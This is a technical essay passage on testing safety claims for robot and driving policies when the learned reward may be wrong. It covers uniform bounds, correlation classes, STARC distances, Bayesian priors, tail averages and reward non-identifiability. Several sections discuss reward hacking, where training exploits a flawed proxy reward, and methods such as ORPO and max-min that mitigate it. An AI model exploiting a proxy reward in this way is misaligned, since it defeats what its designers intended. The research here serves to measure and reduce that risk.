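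Even on the more favourable reading, the 74 per cent applies only to a pair of trajectories drawn at random. The theorem requires the bound to hold for all pairs at once, and the search picks out the worst pair. If the errors on different pairs are independent, as the method assumes for different trajectories, the chance that 20 separate pairs all stay within the bound is 0.74 to the power 20, or about 1 in 400. So δ = 0.1 describes the typical error of the learned reward, but it doesn't give a 74 per cent chance that the driver's true reward is in the class.

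### Spikes and small errors

The reward function in the proof rewards one exact sequence of steering angles and accelerations and penalises every other, even those that differ from it only slightly. No driver wants that, and the function resembles the one that penalised a steering angle of exactly 12 degrees. The bound allows such functions because δ limits the size of a departure but not its shape. A tester could require the departure to vary smoothly. The theorem would then no longer apply, and the break-even distance could only stay the same or rise.

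The spike is less of a problem than it seems when the reward is used to predict a driver, because the collision depends on what the driver does, not why. Sadigh and colleagues learned the reward by assuming that a sequence's probability is proportional to exp(R). If their test kept that scale, a sequence with a reward 0.05 below the best is still e^(−0.05), or about 0.95, times as probable as the best one. The dangerous behaviour at the intersection is therefore almost as probable as the safe behaviour under the learned model, so the collision is worth taking seriously even if the spiky reward is implausible.

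That excuse doesn't apply when judging a policy, because the verdict depends on somebody actually holding the alternative reward. Suppose the learned reward for a resident is 1 for the long way, 0.9 for the path and 0 for the lawn. A robot that takes the path has a regret of 0.1. Raising the reward for the long way by δ and lowering the reward for the path by δ increases the regret by 2δ. With ε = 0.5, the regret reaches ε at δ = 0.2, which is the robot's break-even distance. The path passes a bedroom window, but the break-even distance would be the same if it passed a compost heap instead.

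The bound can also be too tight. Engineers who plan for uncertain rewards often limit the error for each state and action to some constant c. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in certain states. A c large enough to cover the cars stranded on the motorway on-ramps would allow equally large errors everywhere else. Even a small c can allow a much larger change in the return, because the errors add up over a run. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 per step can shift the return by 0.5.

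Real errors in a learned reward may well be large but confined to a few places. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* observes that a proxy can produce a very poor policy even when correcting a few transitions would restore the best one. It also attributes most catalogued cases of reward hacking to proxies that set rewards too high, so its training method favours lowering the reward of bad behaviour over raising the reward of good behaviour. A tester could similarly allow alternatives to fall far below the learned reward in a few places but keep them close to it elsewhere.

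### Correlation with the learned reward

The correlation condition from Laidlaw and colleagues covers only what a base policy visits, so it allows large errors elsewhere. Their inequality gives a lower bound on a policy's return across all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) find the exact worst case over this class in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

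Start by putting every reward on the same scale. Subtract its average over the base policy's visits and divide by its standard deviation over those visits. The proxy X and the alternative R now both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is the average of X times R. We can therefore write any alternative with correlation r as

R = rX + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with X. The tester may choose Z freely.

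Let L(s, a) be the tested policy's occupancy of a state and action divided by the base policy's. The tested policy's average reward per step (with later steps counting less) is the base policy's average of L times R. Since R averages 0, it is also the average of (L − 1) times R. The average of (L − 1)² is the χ² from the inequality. Write P for the tested policy's return under X. Taking the part PX out of L − 1 leaves a remainder whose mean square is χ² − P². Z affects the return only through this remainder, and it lowers the return most when it points in exactly the opposite direction. The worst return is therefore

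rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

The base policy scores 0 on this scale, so a negative result means the tested policy does worse than the base policy under some reward in the class. If P is positive, adding alternatives with a correlation above r doesn't change the worst case.

Suppose a courier used the lawn, the path and the long way equally often, and the robot always takes the path. L is 3 for the path and 0 for the other routes, so χ² = (2² + 1² + 1²)/3 = 2. Suppose also that the learned reward on the common scale is 1 for the path, 0.37 for the long way and −1.37 for the lawn. Then P = 1, and at r = 0.8 the worst return is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The reward function that produces this return is 1.11 for the long way, 0.20 for the path and −1.31 for the lawn.

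This looks like the preference of a resident who would rather not have a robot outside the bedroom. The robot still scores higher than the courier, who averages 0, so it passes a test that uses the courier's average as its threshold. Its regret is 0.91, because it could have taken the long way, so it would violate a claim that limits regret to 0.5.

Now suppose the courier took the path on only one delivery in five. χ² rises to 4, and if P is still 1, the worst return is 0.8 − 0.6 × √3 = −0.24. The robot behaves as before but fails the test, because the courier's deliveries now provide less evidence about the path.

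Setting the worst return to 0 gives a break-even correlation of

r = √(1 − P²/χ²).

This is 0.71 for χ² = 2 and 0.87 for χ² = 4. The inequality from Laidlaw and colleagues is a little looser, with lower limits of 0.19 and −0.25 in the two cases, but it crosses 0 at the same correlation, so either formula works for judging a policy against the base policy.

The worst reward combines the proxy with a penalty on the places that the tested policy visits more often than the proxy alone would explain. This is the same penalty as in the vacuous counterexample built from the difference between two occupancy measures. The correlation requirement limits the penalty's weight, to 0.6 when r = 0.8, but doesn't exclude it.

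### Places the base policy never visits

The mean, the standard deviation and the correlation are all computed over the base policy's visits. A place with no visits doesn't affect them, so an alternative can assign it any value. Suppose the robot spends one step in 10,000 at a spot where the courier never went. A reward of −1,000,000 there lowers the robot's average reward by 100 per step, and the tester can always choose a larger penalty. Any policy that even occasionally goes where the base policy never went therefore has an unlimited worst case, including a considerate robot that differs only in keeping away from the windows.

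Laidlaw and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because it covers the errors that training exploits. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so their driving provides little evidence of how bad that would be. But a counterexample that depends on a penalty for stopping there is vacuous for a tester unless there is a separate reason to believe in the penalty.

The problem is milder in places that the base policy visits, but only rarely. If the tested policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a place where the base policy spends 0.01 per cent, that place alone adds about 1 to χ². Choosing actions similar to the base policy's doesn't prevent the problem either. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy action by action, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and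 colleagues prove that almost no measure of the difference between action probabilities can give a general lower limit on true reward.

Estimating χ² is also hard in large environments. Both groups train a neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart and read the ratio L from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little and missed visits to places the base policy never goes. Their bound on the network's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, their network detected no visits to such places, and they suspect it may have missed rare events.

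### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues used their inequality to design a training method called ORPO, which maximises the proxy minus a penalty for distance from the base policy. With a χ² penalty, ORPO beat the base policy in all five environments where training on the proxy alone had been disastrous. True reward rose from −2,280 to −1,150 in traffic, from −12.26 to −11.17 in the pandemic simulation, from −72,600 to −47,600 for insulin, from 5.86 to 9.17 for tomato watering and from 16.37 to 16.94 for the chatbot. Training with a penalty on action probabilities instead did not improve on the base policy for insulin. These results use the best penalty strength for each environment, which the experimenters found by looking at the true reward.

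Liu and colleagues train directly against the worst reward in the class and call this method max-min. The table compares it with ORPO. The worst case is in standard deviations of reward under the base policy, which itself scores 0, and the last three columns give the true reward. (The base policies' scores differ slightly from those in the earlier experiments, and in traffic a good deal, so only comparisons within the table are safe.)

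| Environment | r | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True, base | True, ORPO | True, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands for true reward) | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

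Max-min has the milder worst case in every row, but every worst case in the table is negative. Used as a pass-or-fail test against the base policy, the correlation class rejects all ten policies, although nine of them beat the base policy under the true reward. At these values of r, a tester therefore learns almost nothing from the existence of a counterexample.

The sizes of the worst cases also need caution. When Liu and colleagues also evaluated the max-min traffic policy at r = 0.1, its worst case fell from −268 to −2,795. Under the formula, the worst case for a fixed policy with such a large χ² should change by only about 4 per cent between those two correlations. Whatever caused the gap, it would be unwise to take the −268 literally.

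These figures leave out visits to places that the base policy never reached. The tomato robot moves on a small grid, so Liu and colleagues could count such visits and include their effect on the worst case, given a lowest possible reward. ORPO spends 0.025 per cent of its time in those places and max-min 0.001 per cent. If the lowest reward is −10,000, ORPO's worst case becomes about −4.0 and max-min's about −1.5. With a better-trained network, ORPO has a worst case of −1.09 in the places the base policy did reach, which is milder than max-min's. But it visits the other places about three times as often as max-min does, so max-min has the milder overall worst case only if the lowest reward is below about −13,500. A tester who uses a correlation class therefore has to state a lowest reward or separately report the time spent in places the base policy never reached.

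Liu and colleagues also try a narrower class, in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In traffic, ORPO's worst case shrinks from −19,600 to −0.69, and a policy trained for this class passes with +0.20. A designer can also read the worst reward, since it is now a short list of weights. But passing depends on which features are included. In the pandemic simulation, a policy that passed with +0.65 dropped to −0.17 once the features included political cost, which the proxy had left out.

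### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each of several values of r and chose the value with the best worst-case return. This is a reasonable way to tune a training method, but in a test the policy's performance would then determine which reward functions the claim covers. The tester therefore needs to choose r independently of that performance.

One of their suggestions is to ask a person to score a sample of the base policy's states and actions, then calculate the correlation between these scores and the learned reward, with a confidence interval. With 100 independent scores and a sample correlation of 0.8, the standard 95 per cent interval is about 0.72 to 0.86. The robot with a break-even correlation of 0.71 passes at every correlation in that interval, and the one with 0.87 fails at every correlation in it. Successive steps of one run are not independent,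 so the scores should come from many separate runs. People also find it harder to give numerical scores than to make comparisons.

### Distances that follow the ranking of policies

Correlation ignores a reward's scale and any constant added to it, but it can still treat two rewards as different when they differ only by shaping that leaves preferences unchanged. Plain distance between tables of reward values is a worse measure. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks any two policies. The tables for 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are almost identical, but the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

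The distances in *STARC* (standardised reward comparison) avoid both problems. The tester canonicalises the two rewards, which removes shaping and redistribution, divides each by a measure of its size, and then measures the distance d between them. The result is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

These distances bound regret from both sides. Suppose somebody replaces policy π₁ with policy π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. Under R₁ the switch may be a loss, which we can express as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns under R₁. *STARC* proves that there are positive constants L and U such that

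- no such switch loses more than U × d, and
- some such switch loses at least L × d.

The upper limit means that a nearby alternative can't do much harm. The lower limit means that a distant alternative disagrees about something important, so the boundary doesn't exclude harmless alternatives just because of how they are written. Any two distance measures with both properties agree up to constant factors.

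One choice makes the upper constant easy to find. Use the gap between the best and worst returns as the measure of size, and use the same gap for the difference between the two standardised rewards. Call that difference D. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁, R₁) − J(π₂, R₁) ≤ J(π₁, D) − J(π₂, D) ≤ d,

so U = 1.

The two residents who value the path at 0.9 and 0.1 both give the long way 1 and the lawn 0, so both rewards already have a gap of 1. Their difference is 0.8 for the path and 0 for the other routes, so d = 0.8. The upper limit is exact here. The resident who values the path at 0.1 rates a robot that takes the long way one time in ten and otherwise crosses the lawn as highly as a robot that takes the path. For the other resident, switching from the path to this mix lowers the value by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1.

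The same reasoning gives a guarantee for a safety claim. A policy with proportional regret g under the learned reward has proportional regret of at most g + d under any alternative at distance d. Suppose the path is worth 0.9 under the learned reward, so the robot on the path has g = 0.1. With ε = 0.5, the claim holds under every alternative closer than 0.4. Lowering the path's value to 0.5 gives an alternative at distance 0.4 with a regret of exactly 0.5, and any lower value makes the claim false, so the break-even distance is 0.4.

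A large distance alone doesn't show that a policy performs badly, because the lower limit guarantees a loss for some pair of policies, which may not include the one being tested. For example, a robot that always goes the long way has no regret under either resident's reward, even though the two rewards are 0.8 apart.

### How well the distances work in practice

*STARC* also tests how well various distances track regret. For 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, it calculates the regret from optimising one reward when the other is true. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a distance that used value-adjusted levelling, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two older distances that remove shaping but not redistribution. Measuring size and distance differently raised the 0.856 to 0.873, while a bad combination of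 these measures lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

EPIC still has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities and that its upper limit on loss holds in every environment. But that limit scales with the size of the numbers in the reward table, which can be huge even when the best and worst returns are close together, so it may be too loose to use. For a claim about one new environment, it is better to recalculate the STARC distance with that environment's transition probabilities.

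In large environments the tester has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the original reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with an extra target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order is right, but the shaped copy's real distance is 0 and the reversed reward's is 2. Noise evidently pulled the estimates towards 1.41, the distance between two unrelated rewards on this scale. A tester can check for this by including a shaped copy in the list. If the copy's estimated distance is 0.90, a break-even distance of 1.0 is barely distinguishable from 0.

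### Which boundary to use

The uniform bound is best for predicting people over a short horizon. A driver could easily take a slightly worse action than the model predicts, and the theorem reduces the safety test to a fast search over actions.

The correlation class fits a claim that a new policy will do no worse than present practice, provided that present practice is varied and the new policy stays within that range of behavior. A courier who always took the same route would be useless as a base policy, because the reward would never vary over the courier's visits and the correlation would be undefined. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the class also suits learned rewards, because a reward that fits held-out data from the base policy should correlate with the true reward under that policy.

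A STARC distance is the natural choice for limiting proportional regret in a known environment, because its radius translates directly into regret. It is the wrong choice when rewards are measured in a real unit, such as pounds of damage, because it assigns distance 0 to reward functions that differ only in scale.

### Reporting the break-even distance

With any of these measures, a verdict at one radius doesn't show how close the decision was. The lane change passes at δ = 0.1 but would fail at δ = 0.12. If the tester reports its break-even distance of 0.11, a reader who trusts the learned reward less can reach a different verdict without repeating the search. Reporting this distance also removes the temptation to adjust the radius until the policy passes.

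Finding the radius at which a policy starts to fail takes little extra work. Enlarging the radius only adds reward functions, so a policy that fails at one radius fails at every larger one. The tester can therefore start with an interval that contains the threshold and keep halving it by searching for a failure at the midpoint. Ten searches narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. For a correlation class, the formula gives the break-even correlation from P and χ² without a search. A lower break-even correlation is better because the policy still passes when the learned and true rewards are more weakly correlated.

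Many searches can find failures but cannot rule them out. A report should therefore give both the largest radius at which an exact method or a guarantee excludes failure and the smallest radius at which the search found one. For the robot on the path, both are 0.4. For the intersection, Sadigh and colleagues give only the second number, 0.025. The report should also state the distance measure, the reward function that first broke the claim, and the scale of the learned reward, since 0.025 could be large or small depending on that scale.

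The tester should measure the break-even distance inside the feasible set where possible. For example, suppose the resident has said that the robot on the path is better than the one that tosses a coin. The counterexamples just beyond 0.4 all contradict that answer, so the robot on the path has no break-even distance at ε = 0.5.

To judge whether a break-even distance is large, the tester can compare it with the distances between rewards fitted to real people. The tester can fit a reward to each resident and measure how far apart those rewards lie, or fit one resident's reward separately to each half of the data and measure the distance between the two results. If the rewards of two residents of the same house lie 0.8 apart and the policy first fails at a distance of 0.4 from the learned reward, the failure requires a change half as large as the difference between the two residents.

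## Using priors to judge which alternatives are credible

A break-even distance is the same whether the path passes a bedroom window or a compost heap, although far more people would mind the path past the window. The tester therefore also needs to know how likely a given departure from the learned reward is. A prior provides this. It is the set of probabilities that the tester assigns to reward functions before seeing how this particular person behaves. Evidence and distance determine only which rewards are in the class, and the prior then gives each of those rewards a weight.

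### Updating a prior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a prior with demonstrations. They assume a noisily rational person who picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q(s, a) is the best return obtainable after taking a. The tester multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probabilities of all the observed actions under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

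Suppose the tester doesn't know which of two earlier residents lives in the house, the one who values the path at 0.9 or the one who values it at 0.1. (Both value the long way at 1 and the lawn at 0.) At β = 0.5, the two reward functions predict these choices:

| | Long way | Path | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path worth 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Path worth 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The tester starts with a probability of 20 per cent that the path is worth 0.1, or odds of 0.25 to 1. Each time the resident steers the long way, the odds are multiplied by 0.77/0.51, or about 1.5. Five such deliveries raise them to 1.9 to 1, a probability of 66 per cent. If the resident then takes the path once, the odds are multiplied by 0.3 and the probability drops to 37 per cent. At ε = 0.5, the robot on the path fails only if the path is worth 0.1, so these are also the probabilities that the safety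 claim is false.

A tester who started at 1 per cent would have reached only 7 per cent after the same five deliveries. With enough deliveries the starting point would stop mattering, because the two rewards predict different behaviour. When two rewards predict the same behaviour, further deliveries do not change their relative probability. If the prior makes the resident who minds ruts three times as likely as the one who minds every crossing, the ratio stays at three to one however many dry deliveries the tester records.

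### Choosing the shape of the prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a tester who knows nothing about the reward. For problems where most states have little or no reward, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero. For planning tasks with a few valuable goals, they use a distribution with peaks at the low and high ends. For a dungeon game, where neighbouring states probably have similar rewards, they use a prior that links neighbours.

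Two priors that look alike can assign very different probabilities to disasters. For a Gaussian and a Laplace prior centred at zero with the same standard deviation, the probability that a reward lies more than four standard deviations from zero is about 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian and 1 in 290 under the Laplace. A safety test depends heavily on such extreme values, and ordinary behaviour may provide little evidence about them.

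Methods that return a single reward can have a built-in prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an early algorithm by Ng and Russell returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator is optimal and the whole policy is known. They advise against summarising the posterior by its highest peak, because the posterior typically has several peaks.

One way to sample from the posterior is to move step by step over a grid of reward functions. The sampler always accepts a move to a more probable neighbour. It accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by that of the current reward function. Each move may require planning again, which is slow in large environments. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that handles more dimensions than earlier Bayesian work while still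 estimating the full uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common shortcut for language models. A network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, and a second Gaussian, centred on the most probable weights, approximates the posterior. A tester can draw sets of weights from this second Gaussian and treat each set as an alternative reward. Comparisons between answers narrow the distribution only in directions where the compared answers differ in z. In every other direction the variance stays at 1/λ, so the prior alone determines how extreme the alternatives are, as with the ruts.

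### From a posterior to a verdict

A posterior doesn't pass or fail a policy until the tester chooses a rule. Suppose that three reward functions remain for the household, with these probabilities:

| Resident | Probability | Regret of the robot on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind the path | 0.70 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers the long way | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| Is hiding from a violent former partner and fears leaked footage | 0.03 | 10 |

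One rule is to build a credible set. The tester adds reward functions, starting with the most probable, until the set holds a stated share of the probability, and the claim must hold for every function in the set. Another rule is to keep every reward function whose probability is at least some fraction of the most probable one's. A third is to average the regret over the worst tail of the posterior, such as the worst 5 per cent.

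With ε = 0.5, the rules disagree.

| Rule | Regret that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole posterior | 0.35 | Pass |
| 95 per cent credible set | 0.2 | Pass |
| 99 per cent credible set | 10 | Fail |
| Cutoff at 1/10 of the most probable | 0.2 | Pass |
| Cutoff at 1/100 of the most probable | 10 | Fail |
| Average over the worst 5 per cent | 6.1 | Fail |

The first two residents account for 97 per cent of the probability, so the 95 per cent credible set leaves out the person in hiding, even if the regret for that person were a million. The worst 5 per cent consists of that person's 3 per cent and 2 per cent from the second resident, so its average regret is (0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.2)/0.05 ≈ 6.1.

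The tail average can also be the more lenient rule. If the third resident's regret were 0.6, the tail average would be 0.44 and the robot would pass, but it would still fail under the 99 per cent credible set and the lower cutoff. Under those two rules, the robot fails if any credible reward breaks the limit, whereas the tail average also depends on how far regret exceeds the limit and how probable that reward is.

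The first two rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the alternatives. If the list contains ten slightly different versions of the third reward, each has a probability of 0.003, which is less than 1/100 of the first reward's 0.70, so the cutoff drops all ten and the robot passes. If the tester instead splits the first reward into 70 versions, the third reward becomes the second most probable on the list, so even the 95 per cent credible set includes it and the robot fails. The tail average stays at 6.1 in both cases, as long as the versions give the same regret. A tester who uses a credible set or a cutoff therefore has to merge duplicates first, and should check whether near-duplicates affect the verdict.

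### Averaging over the worst tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, recommend the tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk, over value at risk, which is the threshold where the tail begins. In the example, that threshold is a regret of 0.2, however large the regrets beyond it are. They also object that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, but this matters less to a tester, who has a fixed policy and only needs to sort the regrets.

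With a finite list of rewards, the edge of the tail can fall in the middle of one reward's probability, as it does with the second resident. Brown, Niekum and Petrik use a formula that handles this automatically. Written for regret and the worst 5 per cent, it is

tail average = min over σ of [σ + (1/0.05) × expected value of max(0, regret − σ)].

At σ = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 20 × 0.03 × 9.8 = 6.1, as before.

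In one of their examples, a factory must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows as the machine gets older. The policy with the best average return never replaces anything, while the policy with the best average over the worst 1 per cent of cases always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it.

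Their other example shows that the tail also depends on what the tester measures. A single demonstration on a grid crosses only white cells, so the penalty for red cells remains uncertain. A policy trained to maximize the tail average of its return takes a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a large penalty too. A policy trained on the difference between its return and the demonstrator's avoids red cells altogether, even though both policies use the same posterior. For a claim about regret, the tester should therefore compute the tail of the regret, even if the developer trained the policy on the tail of another quantity.

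Both tails are estimated from 2,000 sampled rewards, so the worst 1 per cent contains only 20. A reward with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 14 per cent chance of never appearing in 2,000 independent samples. If the tester already has a particular disaster in mind, it is better to calculate its posterior weight directly than to hope it appears in the sample.

### How low to set a cutoff

The fractions 1/10 and 1/100 in the example were arbitrary. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a cutoff from the risk of excluding the truth. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If every member is equally credible, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper limit on the true probability. If some are less credible, the committee can exclude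 those whose theories are implausible enough.

The rule ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability. It keeps a theory if that theory's posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. To keep the chance of ever excluding the true theory at or below δ, however much data arrives, the tester can choose any α below δp, where p is the true theory's prior probability.

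The proof uses one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that this quantity never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, because otherwise stopping when it first did so would give an average above the starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δp, where p is its prior probability. The probabilities of all the theories sum to 1, so the true theory also has at least a fraction δp of the total probability of any group it belongs to, and the rule keeps it.

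For a safety test, each theory can combine a reward function with a model of how the person acts on it, and harm can mean a regret above ε. If the true theory has a prior of at least 1 in 100 and the tester accepts an error of 5 per cent, α must be below 1 in 2,000. At that level, the reward function of the person in hiding stays in the class and the robot on the path fails the test. The guarantee doesn't require data that distinguish all the theories, so it also covers the two residents who disagree about ruts. It gives no protection if the true theory has a prior of zero.

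Such low cutoffs make a test cautious. In a simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chooses among ten slot machines, and a payout above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the payouts work, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below about 1 in 20,000. When α was close to 0, the safety rule blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. The rule blocked few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At high values of α, the rule's estimate of the danger was also usually too low for actions that had an even chance of causing an explosion.

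### The designer's reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a written reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, and that its meaning depends on the environments the designer had in mind. This gives testers a reason to be cautious about putting most of the prior close to any reward function already used in training, as they may be tempted to do.

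They assume that a designer is likelier to write down a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by the designer's true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training).

Here β measures how skilled the designer is, so a higher value means fewer mistakes. Suppose two possible true rewards differ only in how they score lava, and the training environment contains no lava. Every behaviour in training then has the same return under both, so the written reward is equally probable under both. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about the true score for lava, whatever score the designer gave it.

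In one experiment, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but the test maps are 5 per cent lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava. Another robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. When the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, this method reliably avoided the lava. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

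Suppose the delivery robot's makers trained it in gardens with no bedroom windows and wrote a reward for speed and undamaged grass. The lack of a term for windows is no evidence that residents don't care about them, so the tester should keep the prior's spread over that term's weight. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) suggests having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating each reward as another observation of what they intend. A reward written for a garden with a bedroom window beside the path would give evidence about windows.

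In the lava experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by choosing the worst sampled reward separately at each step of a route than by choosing one for the whole route. This makes sense for planning because no single sample has to get every type of terrain right. The method does not carry over to a safety test, where a counterexample has to be one reward function that somebody might hold. Combining one sample's penalty for paths with another's penalty for lawns may produce a reward function that nobody would hold.

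The method also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They also say the method can't work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by the red, green and blue values of its colour, a weighted sum of those values probably could not express what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior and a posterior that a computer can approximate, which leaves the choice of possible rewards to the user.

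### Preferring simple rewards

When there are no data on how common different preferences are, simplicity is an obvious guide. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use two forms of simplicity to choose among rewards that may change over time and that explain the same noisily rational behaviour equally well.

The first form prefers the reward that changes least often. If one reward explains a resident's steering all morning and another explains it all afternoon, that is a better explanation than a reward that changes with every delivery. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour before starting another. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes. The second form prefers rewards built from the fewest features, a harder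 problem that the paper solves approximately.

Sparsity priors make a learned reward easier to read, but they are a risky guide to which counterexamples to dismiss. If a resident's behaviour contains no evidence about a concern such as lava, the sparsest explanation leaves it out. A tester who kept only that explanation would have a robot with no reason to avoid lava. Sparsity priors do less damage when the tester keeps the full posterior. A Laplace prior on the lava weight peaks at zero but still gives some probability to a large penalty, which can show up in a tail average.

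### When the planner is unknown too

Each update so far has assumed a particular link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Perfect optimisation is one planner and noisy rationality is another. People have systematic biases that neither captures, so one might try to infer the planner and the reward together and use simplicity to choose between the possible pairs.

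Armstrong and Mindermann show why this fails. Suppose that a resident always steers the long way. Three odd pairs explain this perfectly:

- The resident wants nothing, and the planner goes the long way whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the resident does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the resident does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

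The complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behaviour also gives a way to compute that behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, so the behaviour is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. Each of the three odd pairs needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation.

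The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how biased people are and in what circumstances, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details depend on human judgements that vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, though they offer this as a conjecture. If they are right, a simplicity prior strongly favours odd explanations over the sensible one. When each extra bit of program halves the probability, an explanation 100 bits longer than an odd one is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. More observations cannot change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

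We can show without a conjecture that the reversed reward is about as simple as the true one. If we negate the true reward and have the planner undo the negation before it acts, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. A simplicity prior therefore gives about as much weight to a resident who wants the robot to avoid the bedroom as to one who wants it at the window and is very bad at getting it there. Including both rewards in the class refutes the safety claim for almost every policy, as the proof that pairs R with 1 − R showed.

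These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character and all the others are very long, but such a language would have to contain the true reward already. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking a maximum, in short programs. Marklund and colleagues, who use program length to define their orthogonal value, likewise treat as pathological any language in which the best possible state is the simplest one.

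### Assumptions that rule out the odd pairs

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as a program that simply produces the behaviour. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the reward that copies the behaviour. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three odd pairs, but other odd pairs could split the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion the rule required.

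They conclude that a tester needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. The tester cannot learn these from observation alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Even modest assumptions can exclude some alternatives. One such assumption is that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random. This excludes the reversed reward, under which the resident picks the worst route every time, and the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than random. It doesn't exclude the copying reward, under which the resident is perfectly rational and any robot that behaves differently is at fault. A sparsity prior can exclude that one by requiring the reward to depend on a few features such as noise, speed and damage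 to the grass. Simplicity is therefore useful once the tester has fixed what counts as rational behaviour, as Shehab and colleagues do by assuming noisy rationality before they look for the simplest reward.

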